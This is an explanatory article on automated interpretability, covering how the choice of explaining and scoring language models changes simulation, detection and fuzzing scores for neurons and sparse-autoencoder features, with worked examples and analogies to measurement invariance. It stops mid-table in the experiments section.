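# How the strength of the explaining and scoring models affects automated interpretability scores

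## How language models explain and score neurons and features

In automated interpretability, one language model writes a short description of what part of another language model responds to, and a language model then tests the description. The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. People had labelled neurons by hand before, but the method is attractive because it can cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many to label that way.

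### Neurons, activations and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer contains thousands of small computing elements called neurons. For every token, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can run a large amount of text through the model, pick out the tokens where the neuron's activation is high, and look for what they have in common.

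The texts that activate a neuron often have little in common. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many features.

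Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes the vector $x$ of activations at some point in the subject model, for one token, and tries to rebuild that vector from a few parts:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i .$$

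ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $c_i$ is the amount of that direction in the token at hand. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The direction $f_i$ is an SAE feature and $c_i$ is its activation. Later SAEs change the details (other functions in place of ReLU, separate matrices for taking apart and putting together), but one reads them in the same way. An SAE may have over a hundred thousand features, of which a few dozen are active on a given token. Anthropic offered an analogy in a 2024 post on the same technique: features are combinations of neurons, much as words are combinations of letters.

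Neurons and SAE features are scored in the same way because each has one number per token. Here, "unit" means either one.

Language models fill three roles in the procedure. The subject model contains the units to be explained. The explainer receives examples of a unit's activity and writes an explanation, usually a phrase or a sentence. The scorer uses that explanation to predict what the unit does on other text. In the original method, the scorer predicts a number for every token and is called the simulator. The explainer and scorer together make up the evaluator. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-4 did for Bills and colleagues.

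### Simulate and score

The first step involves only the subject model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which builds on OpenAI's method, reports that the original used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the subject's training data. The subject model processes these excerpts while the researchers record each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they keep the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.

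The explainer receives those five as a list, with one token and its activation per line. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the OpenAI pipeline first sets negative activations to zero, scales the rest linearly to a range from 0 to 10, and rounds to whole numbers. When a neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, a modified prompt lists the non-zero pairs by themselves, so that the explainer doesn't have to find the pattern in long columns of zeros. Cunningham and colleagues print the first five descriptions that GPT-4 produced this way for one of their SAEs, which range from specific ("legal terms and court case references") to very vague ("actions performed by a subject or object").

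Next, the simulator receives the explanation and some new excerpts, without any activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. In the standard protocol, the researcher takes the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the eleven possible numbers and uses their expected value as the prediction. This requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

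The last step compares predicted and true activations. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ for the simulated one, with $t$ running over all the tokens of all the scoring excerpts. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}},$$

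where a bar marks an average over all those tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to be high where the truth is low. As Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. So a simulator doesn't have to know how strongly a unit fires in absolute terms. It has to get the pattern right: which tokens, and how they compare with one another.

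Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a stricter test than correlation, which they called ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university course, the test replaces a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. This change is compared with the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average value. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change them as much as the average value does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked it reasonably well, so correlation became the usual score.

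The result also depends on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Most units are silent most of the time, and a scoring set of ten 64-token excerpts has only 640 tokens, so a rare unit may never fire strongly in randomly chosen text. If it never fires, its true activations are constant, the denominator of the formula is zero and the score is undefined. Researchers usually address this with "top-and-random" scoring, in which half of the excerpts (typically five) come from those on which the unit is most active and half are random. Cunningham and colleagues used this mixture and also required some variation in the random half. Like Bills and colleagues before them, they found that using random excerpts alone gave markedly lower scores, so a simulation score is hard to interpret without knowing how the excerpts were sampled.

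Neurons tend to score low even with the mixture that gives higher scores. Atkinson and Feucht cite an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024, Juang, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two other scores in a blog post, *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features*. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed them further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts text by whether the feature is active. A good explanation should have high recall (it covers most of the text that activates the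 feature) and high precision (it leaves out text that doesn't).

They objected that simulation rewards recall far more than precision. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only when the word follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, yet a simulator that gives every "stop" a high number can still get a good correlation, because a small scoring set built around top excerpts will contain few cases of "stop" in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues add that an SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so most of its variance comes from whether it is on or off. A predictor with only two values could capture most of that variance, which would make the fine grading from 0 to 10 largely misplaced effort.

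Detection asks about whole passages. The scorer reads the explanation and five passages in shuffled order, with nothing marked in them, and returns five digits: 1 for each passage that it judges to contain the feature, 0 for each that it does not. In the EleutherAI version a feature gets 50 active passages, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages on which it is inactive. (Whether the examples come from the whole range or from the top alone is a setting of its own, held fixed in what follows.)

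Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are enclosed in double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether the marks are right. Paulo and colleagues instruct the scorer to count a passage as correct only if every marked token is an instance of the explanation, and tell it that all, some or none of the passages may be correct. EleutherAI's first version used 70 passages in which the feature was active. In 50 of them, the marks were on the tokens that had activated the feature, and in the other 20, they were on roughly the same number of inactive tokens, picked at random. By contrast, in the fuzzing runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the wrong marks are in passages where the feature is not active at all.

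Both tests produce right and wrong answers, and the simplest summary would be the share of right ones. With 50 positive items and 20 negative ones that would mislead: a scorer that answered "yes" to everything would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by working out the two kinds of item separately and averaging:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{positives answered ``yes''}}{\text{all positives}} + \frac{\text{negatives answered ``no''}}{\text{all negatives}}\right).$$

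Under balanced accuracy, the scorer that always answers "yes" gets $\tfrac12(1+0) = 0.5$, and a scorer that guesses by coin flip gets the same on average. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when a study uses equal numbers of positive and negative items, as Paulo and colleagues did with 100 of each. Some papers report a different metric under the same test names. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scores detection and fuzzing by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is also 0.5 for AUC, but an AUC of 0.8 is not equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 0.8.

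Several things make these tasks easier than simulation for the scorer. For a 64-token excerpt, a simulator must produce 64 numbers on an eleven-step scale, whereas detection needs one yes or no. Detection also doesn't require the scorer to know which token sets the feature off, so an explanation that gets the kind of passage right can pass while being vague about the word. In fuzzing the scorer does have to think about tokens, but somebody has already picked out the candidates, and judging a proposal takes less than coming up with it. EleutherAI's post adds that yes-or-no questions about text are closer to what language models have trained on than columns of activations are, and concludes that smaller and faster models can give reliable scores. (They are also much cheaper to run.)

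When the EleutherAI researchers inspected individual features by hand, they found that their fuzzing scorer did about as well as detection on correctly marked passages but failed badly on wrongly marked ones. They suspected that even this easier task was too hard for the scorer.

The three scores agree only in part, and their typical values differ. Across 800 explanations of features from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. The higher correlation makes sense because, for a feature that is almost always at zero, fuzzing and simulation both amount to finding the few tokens where it is not. With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as both explainer and scorer, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.29 on simulation. Explanations assigned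 to features at random scored 0.51, 0.51 and slightly below zero, respectively.

### One invented feature, three scores

Suppose an SAE feature fires on the word "to" only when a destination follows, as in "flew to Oslo" or "the road to Hull", and not in phrases like "wants to sleep". The explainer sees five passages, none of which contains any other use of "to", and writes "the word 'to'" as its explanation. This identifies the right token but leaves out the destination that must follow it.

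As an example of simulation scoring, suppose a feature's true activation in a ten-token sentence is 8 on the second "to" and zero on every other token. The simulator predicts activations based only on the explanation, so it assigns 8 to all four occurrences of "to".

| Token | Ann | has | to | drive | to | Leeds | to | speak | to | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
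| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The average true activation is 0.8 and the average simulated one is 3.2. The top of the Pearson formula comes to $64 - 10 \times 0.8 \times 3.2 = 38.4$. Underneath, the squared deviations add up to 57.6 for the true values and 153.6 for the simulated ones, so

$$r = \frac{38.4}{\sqrt{57.6 \times 153.6}} \approx 0.41 .$$

Had the simulator put 5 on each "to" instead of 8, the answer would be the same.

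For detection, suppose the scorer is given ten new passages and the feature is active on five of them. All five contain "to", so the scorer correctly labels them active. The feature is inactive on the other five, but "to" is one of the most common words in English, and four of these passages contain it in some other use. The scorer wrongly labels those four active and gets only the fifth right. Balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(5/5 + 1/5) = 0.6$, not far above chance.

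Fuzzing uses ten passages on which the feature is active. In five of them, the marked token is the "to" on which the feature is active, and the scorer correctly accepts all five. In the other five, the marked token is an inactive one chosen at random. The scorer correctly rejects the four where this is a word like "Leeds" or "Monday", but wrongly accepts the one where it is the "to" of an infinitive. Balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(5/5 + 4/5) = 0.9$.

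The same explanation of one feature therefore scores 0.9 on fuzzing, 0.6 on detection and 0.41 on simulation. These numbers are not on a common scale, because chance is 0.5 for the first two and 0 for the third. Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 moves chance to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. This gives 0.8 for fuzzing and 0.2 for detection, with simulation in between. The explanation did well on fuzzing because randomly placed wrong marks seldom fell on the one kind of token that would have revealed the missing context. It did worse on detection, where the missing context mattered because random English contains many other "to"s. The simulation score of 0.41 is far from 1 but would be respectable by the standard of the published medians.

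The same explanation can score well on one method and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, which describes linking verbs that add information about a subject, often in a formal tone, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer recognised the verb when it was marked, but in detection it missed passages where the feature was active and accepted others where it was not. The explanation of another feature from the same layer, which mentions web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Any highlighted piece of a web address seems to fit that explanation, so a fuzzing scorer accepts it, whereas a simulator has to predict which pieces activate the feature.

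### Two replaceable models

The ten-token sentence also shows how a score can change while the subject model and its feature stay the same. If a different explaining model takes the destinations into account and writes "the word 'to' before the name of a place", a competent simulator will put its 8 on the second "to" alone, and the correlation will rise from 0.41 to 1. If the original poor explanation instead goes to a weaker simulator that also puts an 8 on the neighbouring words "drive" and "Leeds", the correlation will drop from 0.41 to 0.27.

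Both models vary from study to study, often for reasons unrelated to the units being studied. Lee et al. and Cunningham et al. wanted to follow OpenAI's procedure, but the company's public API did not return the probabilities they needed from GPT-4, so they used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on a new type of SAE, used Google's Gemini Flash both to explain and to simulate. When Chen wanted to rescore old Neuronpedia items, one of the two original scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available, so Chen used another Google model instead.

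The choice of explaining and scoring models matters more when researchers use scores to ask whether large models are harder to interpret than small ones than when they rank the units of one model under one evaluator. OpenAI's announcement reported that its technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain, and that average scores rose with the ability of the explainer. If the units of a large subject model score lower than those of a small one in a study that used different explaining and scoring models, the gap could come from the subject models, the evaluators, or both. Whether such comparisons are valid depends on how much a change of evaluator moves the scores.

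## When a difference in scores is a difference between models

A score has three inputs, so write it as

$$S(u, e, s),$$

where $u$ is the unit, $e$ the explainer and $s$ the scorer. The excerpts, the prompts and the type of score matter too, but assume for now that they stay the same. For a whole subject model $M$, a study reports an average over a sample of units, $\bar S(M, e, s)$. Units in different models do not pair off with one another, so comparing a small model with a large one means comparing two such averages. (van der Ben and colleagues met the same difficulty with SAEs of different types, and compared whole distributions of scores because the features had no counterparts.)

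### One, two or three changes

If only the explainer changes, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the explainer, at least as measured by that scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues used this design when they kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and took explanations from either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. If the same explanations go to a different scorer, the difference comes from the scorer. If only the units change, from those of a small model to those of a large one, the difference comes from the subject models, as measured by this one evaluator.

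Changing two things at once makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in scores. Replacing both the explainer and the scorer on the same units gives the total effect of the new evaluator, but a better explainer and a worse scorer could cancel out unnoticed. Replacing the units along with either model mixes the effects of the two changes.

Two studies from different years typically differ in all three. The difference between their averages is then a sum:

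$$\bar S(\text{large}, e_2, s_2) - \bar S(\text{small}, e_1, s_1) = \underbrace{\bar S(\text{large}, e_2, s_2) - \bar S(\text{small}, e_2, s_2)}_{\text{subject models, new evaluator}} + \underbrace{\bar S(\text{small}, e_2, s_2) - \bar S(\text{small}, e_1, s_1)}_{\text{evaluators, small model}}$$

The two studies give only the left-hand side, so the first term on the right could have any value, with the second making up the rest. Scoring the small model's units with the new evaluator would separate the two terms. Scoring the large model's units with the old evaluator would also separate them, but the two results agree only if the new evaluator changes both models' scores by the same amount.

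### An upgrade that adds the same amount everywhere

In the simplest case, the average score is the sum of one number for the subject model and one for the evaluator, $\bar S = \alpha_M + \beta_E$. The invented scores in this table illustrate the consequences.

| Invented scores, additive case | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Gain from upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small subject model | 0.30 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
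| Large subject model | 0.25 | 0.37 | +0.12 |
| Large minus small | −0.05 | −0.05 | |

The large model scores 0.05 lower than the small one when both are scored with the same evaluator, whether old or new. But suppose one paper reported 0.30 for the small model using the old evaluator, and a later paper reported 0.37 for the large model using the new one. A reader comparing the two papers would wrongly conclude that the large model is easier to explain, even though each paper reported its own measurements correctly.

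This kind of error is easy to correct. The upgrade raises scores by 0.12 regardless of which units are scored, so subtracting 0.12 from the upgraded evaluator's scores corrects every comparison. Scoring an anchor set of units with both evaluators would show how much to subtract.

### An upgrade that helps some units more

Now suppose the small model's units mostly respond to particular words and plain topics, which both evaluators can describe. Some of the large model's units respond to something subtler, such as a premise the writer is about to reject. The new explainer finds this pattern in the examples, but the old one misses it and writes "words in formal arguments". The numbers are again invented.

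| Invented scores, interaction | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Gain from upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small subject model | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 |
| Large subject model | 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.18 |
| Large minus small | −0.10 | +0.05 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, $0.05 - (-0.10) = 0.15$, whereas in the additive table it was zero. Here a study could hold its evaluator constant, do everything else properly, and still report that large models are more opaque when the real cause was its own weak explainer. No single correction would make scores comparable across studies either, because the upgrade adds 0.03 to one model's score and 0.18 to the other's.

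Paulo and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. Explaining a feature by the text that activates it means approximating whatever the subject model computed up to that point, and they warn that this may be hard when the subject is highly capable. They also gave their explainer excerpts of only 32 tokens, and noted that features active over longer stretches would need fewer examples per prompt or a much more powerful explainer. They expect a poor score when a feature has no simple interpretation, but a feature with a simple interpretation that the evaluator missed will get a poor score as well. (The interaction could also run the other way. If the large model's units are beyond both evaluators, the upgrade will help only the small model and widen the gap.)

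Some interactions are less worrying because they come from the scale. Suppose a new scorer doubles the odds of a right answer on every item. A model at 0.90 accuracy goes from odds of 9 to 18, or 0.947, while a model at 0.80 goes from odds of 4 to 8, or 0.889. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, although the odds improved by the same factor for both models, because accuracy can't go above 1. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from memory research, where effects that add up in memory strength become an interaction when measured as the probability of recall. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule. If the lines on a graph of the results do not cross, some order-preserving rescaling will remove the interaction, but no such rescaling can remove a crossing. The reversal in the second table is therefore much stronger evidence of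 a real interaction than a gap that narrows near the top of the scale.

Research on language models as judges of writing shows that a new model can shift scores fairly evenly or change them in opposite directions for weak and strong work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Going from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 raised the average by about a third of a standard deviation, with fairly similar rises of 0.23 for the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.37 for the middle third and 0.41 for the top. Going from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 lowered the average by only 0.11, which could be chance, but it lowered scores for the weak proposals by 0.80 and raised them for the strong ones by 0.43, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. Even with Qwen, a straight-line conversion from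 old scores to new accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. An upgrade can therefore shift group averages fairly evenly while the change in any single item's score remains hard to predict.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the responses fixed and measured how often each judge agreed with the reference labels. Moving from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.678 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs of answers. On PandaLM, a broader set, accuracy fell from 0.779 to 0.769. Judging proposals or answers is a different task from predicting activations, so neither study gives the size of the interaction in automated interpretability, but they make it unsafe to assume that there is none.

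### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face the same question when they compare test scores between countries, or between years. Their name for the condition that makes such comparisons legitimate is measurement invariance, and the standard formal treatment is by Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, restate the definition. Let $y$ be the observed score, $\theta$ the true value behind it and $g$ the group. The measure is invariant if

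$$F(y \mid \theta, g) = F(y \mid \theta),$$

where $F$ is the probability distribution of $y$. Once one knows the true value, knowing the group adds nothing. For automated interpretability, $\theta$ would be how explainable a unit really is and $g$ the evaluator, so that two equally explainable units have the same chance of any given score whichever evaluator they meet.

Wu and colleagues then put the condition into the form of a regression. With one underlying quantity it is

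$$y = \tau + \lambda\theta + \text{residual}.$$

An additive upgrade raises the intercept $\tau$ and leaves the slope $\lambda$ unchanged. If the slope changes, the gain depends on how explainable the unit already was, which is an interaction. But changing the slope can't reverse a ranking as long as $\lambda$ stays positive. For the reversal in the second invented table to occur, the score must depend on at least two properties, perhaps how regular a unit's behaviour is and how easy its pattern is to recognise, and the two evaluators must weight them differently. Zhang and Yang model judges this way, with a set of weights for the criteria as well as an offset.

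The psychologists' hierarchy of conditions matches the comparisons a reader of interpretability papers might want to make. Configural invariance requires only that the same underlying quantities be at work in each group. Weak (or metric) invariance also requires equal slopes. A one-unit difference then means the same thing in each group, as Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) explain in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, so gaps between a small and a large model are comparable across evaluators. Strong invariance adds equal intercepts, which a reader needs before comparing raw averages across papers. The additive case has equal slopes but unequal intercepts, so score gaps within a study remain valid but gaps between studies do not.

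Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances, meaning that neither evaluator is noisier than the other. This matters when counting neurons that score above a high threshold such as 0.8, because a noisier evaluator can put more neurons above it without changing the average score. Wu and colleagues regard all four conditions as necessary. They cite a review of applied psychology in which 99% of the studies that checked for invariance tested the slopes, but only 12% tested the intercepts, which is the check for a uniform shift and was the one most often missing.

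Strict invariance seldom holds in practice, according to *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015). In one of its examples, soldiers filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress before and after deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan. The relation between their answers and the underlying stress had changed, which made a before-and-after comparison virtually impossible.

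Changes to the test produced much of an apparent trend in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American students. Between 1984 and 1986, reading performance seemed to fall substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). Zwick (1992) attributes the drop partly to changes in the assessment, including the order of its contents. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members of an expert panel thought the changes might have hurt poorer students in particular, which would make the effect an interaction. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, held that the declines were real. A later analysis still found a slight decline that could not be fully explained, and Education Week's *Anomaly* (1990) quotes the researchers' advice: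 "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions for long-range trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Three designs and their questions

Following that advice means using one evaluator for subject models of every size, which corresponds to comparing scores within a single column of the tables. This comparison shows how well that evaluator can account for the units of each model, without any assumptions about other evaluators. Concluding that "large models are harder to explain" requires assuming that a better evaluator would find roughly the same gap. In the second table, the gap is −0.10 with the old evaluator and +0.05 with the new one, so relying on a single column would have been misleading. Repeating the study with an evaluator of very different strength is the obvious check. The evaluator also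 has to be strong enough to score above chance on the hardest units, or the averages will bunch together at the low end of the scale.

Researchers who use the newest evaluator in each study test how good an explanation they can currently get for that study's subject model, which is sensible for anyone who wants to use the explanations. A collection of such studies records what the field had achieved by each date, but a line drawn through their scores mixes progress in evaluators with differences between subject models. In the second table, that line would run diagonally from 0.30 to 0.38.

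A third design scales the evaluator with the subject model. For example, each model could explain its own units, or the evaluator could always be ten times the size of the subject. In a two-by-two table, this design compares the same diagonal cells, 0.30 and 0.38, but the pairing is deliberate and tests whether the ability to explain keeps pace with the model being explained. This is relevant to the largest models, for which no larger explainer exists. If scores stayed flat as the models grew, the evaluator's gains would have offset any extra difficulty in explaining the subject, but the size of each effect would remain unknown. The researcher also has to set the scaling rule beforehand, because using whatever evaluator was available would repeat the second design.

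### Is the strongest evaluator always right?

One can reasonably argue for ignoring most of this, because each score is a lower bound on how explainable a unit is. If an explanation lets some scorer predict a unit's activations with a correlation of 0.6, the unit is at least that explainable, and a score of 0.3 from a weaker evaluator doesn't change that. On this view, one should use whichever evaluator gives the highest score.

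Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about probes, which are models trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, off another model's internal representations. They wanted the mutual information between the property $T$ and the representation $R$, that is, how much knowing $R$ reduces one's uncertainty $H$ about $T$. A probe $q$ gives

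$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the uncertainty that remains when one predicts with the probe. The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative. So a better probe can only bring the estimate closer to the truth, and the received preference for simple probes was a mistake.

The argument applies reasonably well to explanation scores when the question is how explainable a given unit is in absolute terms. It favours the evaluator that scores highest, which may not be the newest. Zhang and Yang found that 93% of proposals received the same score after the change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. A scorer that failed in this way would be useless as a measure, however recent it was. The bound also concerns expected scores, so the best score from many runs on a handful of excerpts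 may be partly due to luck.

A less obvious difficulty is saying what the score is a lower bound on. A unit's activation is a fixed calculation on the text. If explanations could be any length, one could write out the whole calculation, a sufficiently able scorer could carry it out, and every unit would score 1. Pimentel and colleagues reached a parallel result: under a mild assumption, the representations of BERT (a language model from Google) hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. They concluded that the field needed a formal account of how easy the information is to extract. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) develops this idea using V-information, the information that a specified family of models can extract. If scorers are limited in a similar way, what the score bounds depends on which scorers are allowed. If the aim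 is an explanation that people can use, a score that only a superhuman scorer could achieve is a lower bound on the wrong quantity.

For trends the argument fails even when every score is a valid lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the evaluator falls short of the best attainable average for a subject model. Then

$$\text{true gap} = \text{observed gap} + (\delta_{\text{large}} - \delta_{\text{small}}).$$

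Both shortfalls are at least zero, but their difference can be positive or negative. Suppose that in the second invented table the best attainable average is 0.60 for both models, so there is no true gap. The old evaluator falls short by 0.30 on the small model and 0.40 on the large one, which gives a gap of −0.10. The new evaluator falls short by 0.27 and 0.22, which gives a gap of +0.05. Its bounds are tighter on both models, but the gap is still an error.

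Pimentel and colleagues had this problem when they compared BERT's representations with a control that kept only each word's identity, not its context. BERT's representations cannot contain less information than the control, but for part-of-speech tagging the estimate for BERT was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages. The error in their comparison is a difference between two divergences, like the difference between two shortfalls in the formula above. They write that they had not found a remedy.

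High scores limit how far the measured gap between two models can be from the true gap, because no score can exceed 1. If detection gives 0.95 for the small model and 0.90 for the large one, each model's best attainable score lies between its measured score and 1, so the true gap (large minus small) is between −0.10 and +0.05. With simulation scores of 0.30 and 0.20, the true gap could be anywhere from −0.80 to +0.70.

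All of this assumes that the score depends on the explanation. Chen proposes accepting that only if the scorer beats the best rule that never reads the explanation, such as one that counts marked tokens, and stops beating it when given another unit's explanation. Otherwise, a high score may reflect how the test items were built, and it no longer bounds the quality of the explanation. Choosing the highest-scoring evaluator could then worsen the problem by favouring the one that is best at picking up cues in the test items.

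### What a better simulator can improve

"Stronger" has so far meant "higher-scoring", and a simulator can become better in ways that do not raise its score. Chen's first proposition sorts them out by splitting each activation into its passage's average and the token's deviation from that average. The simulation score then becomes

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w + \hat\eta\,\eta\; r_b .$$

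Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted deviations within passages, and $r_b$ is the correlation between true and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

For example, suppose there are two passages of four tokens each, and a unit has activation 8 on the third token of the first passage and 0 everywhere else, so $\eta^2 = 1/7$. One simulator detects the topic but cannot locate the relevant token, so it predicts 2 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second. Its within-passage term is zero, and its score is $\eta$, about 0.38. Another simulator predicts 8 for the correct token and for one wrong token in the second passage, and 0 elsewhere. Its passage averages are equal, so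 its between-passage term is zero, and its score is $0.71 \times 0.93 \approx 0.65$.

A simulator can therefore raise its score by telling active passages from inactive ones, or by finding the right tokens inside a passage. Getting the overall size of its numbers right doesn't help, so the step in OpenAI's procedure that fitted the simulated activations to the true ones with a straight line made no difference to the score, provided the line sloped upwards. Only straight-line rescaling leaves the score unchanged. If the true values are 0, 1 and 2 and the simulator predicts 0, 1 and 4, the order is perfect but the correlation falls to 0.96. Raising all the predictions in some passages but not in others also changes the score. As those additions grow, they outweigh the differences between tokens, and the score ends up no higher than $\eta$.

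The passage-level part can be large. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found an average $\eta$ of 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. A predictor that knew only each passage's true average would have beaten GPT-4. Chen then gave GPT-4's explanations for these neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The average score rose by 0.037, of which 0.027 came from the between-passage term. But on features of the much smaller GPT-2 small, with passages cut at random positions around the activating tokens, most of Jev's score of 0.331 came from within passages (0.285) rather than between them (0.045).

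Since $\eta$ depends on the units and the test passages, the same improvement in a simulator can raise scores by different amounts for different subject models. If many of a large model's units stay active throughout a passage on some topic, their $\eta$ is high, and their scores will rise a good deal when the simulator gets better at recognising topics. Scores will rise much less for a small model whose units each fire on a single word. In a study that reports only the pooled correlation, this will appear as a change in the gap between the models. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately, which would let readers see where such a change came from.

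## Experiments that change the explainer and keep the scorer

In 2023, Bills and colleagues ran the first experiment that changed only the explainer. They varied its size, and in separate experiments they varied the size of the simulator and the subject model. Average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, although Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by human contractors.

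Bills and colleagues also raised scores without changing the explaining model. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then had it revise the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. So an explainer consists of a model and a procedure, and changing either can change the score.

EleutherAI repeated the comparison on SAE features in 2024. Language models of several sizes explained 350 features of GPT-2, and one of the researchers explained 35 by hand. Llama 3 70B scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing. Better models wrote better explanations, with open models somewhat behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers judged the models' explanations similar to the human ones, but a human advantage of a few hundredths could easily go unnoticed with only 35 features. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of about 0.14,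 which is typical for fuzzing, the average score has a standard error of 0.024 for 35 features and 0.007 for 350.

### A plateau above 70 billion parameters

Paulo and colleagues published fuller results the following year, covering more than 500 SAE features. Two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person wrote the explanations, and Llama 3.1 70B scored them using fuzzing, detection and simulation. The person explained only 100 features, and the simulation scores also cover only 100.

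They also computed an embedding score, which takes less compute because a small model with 400 million parameters replaces the usual scorer. The model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the explanation. The score is the AUC of that ranking. The table gives the median score for each explainer.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
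|---|---|---|---|---|
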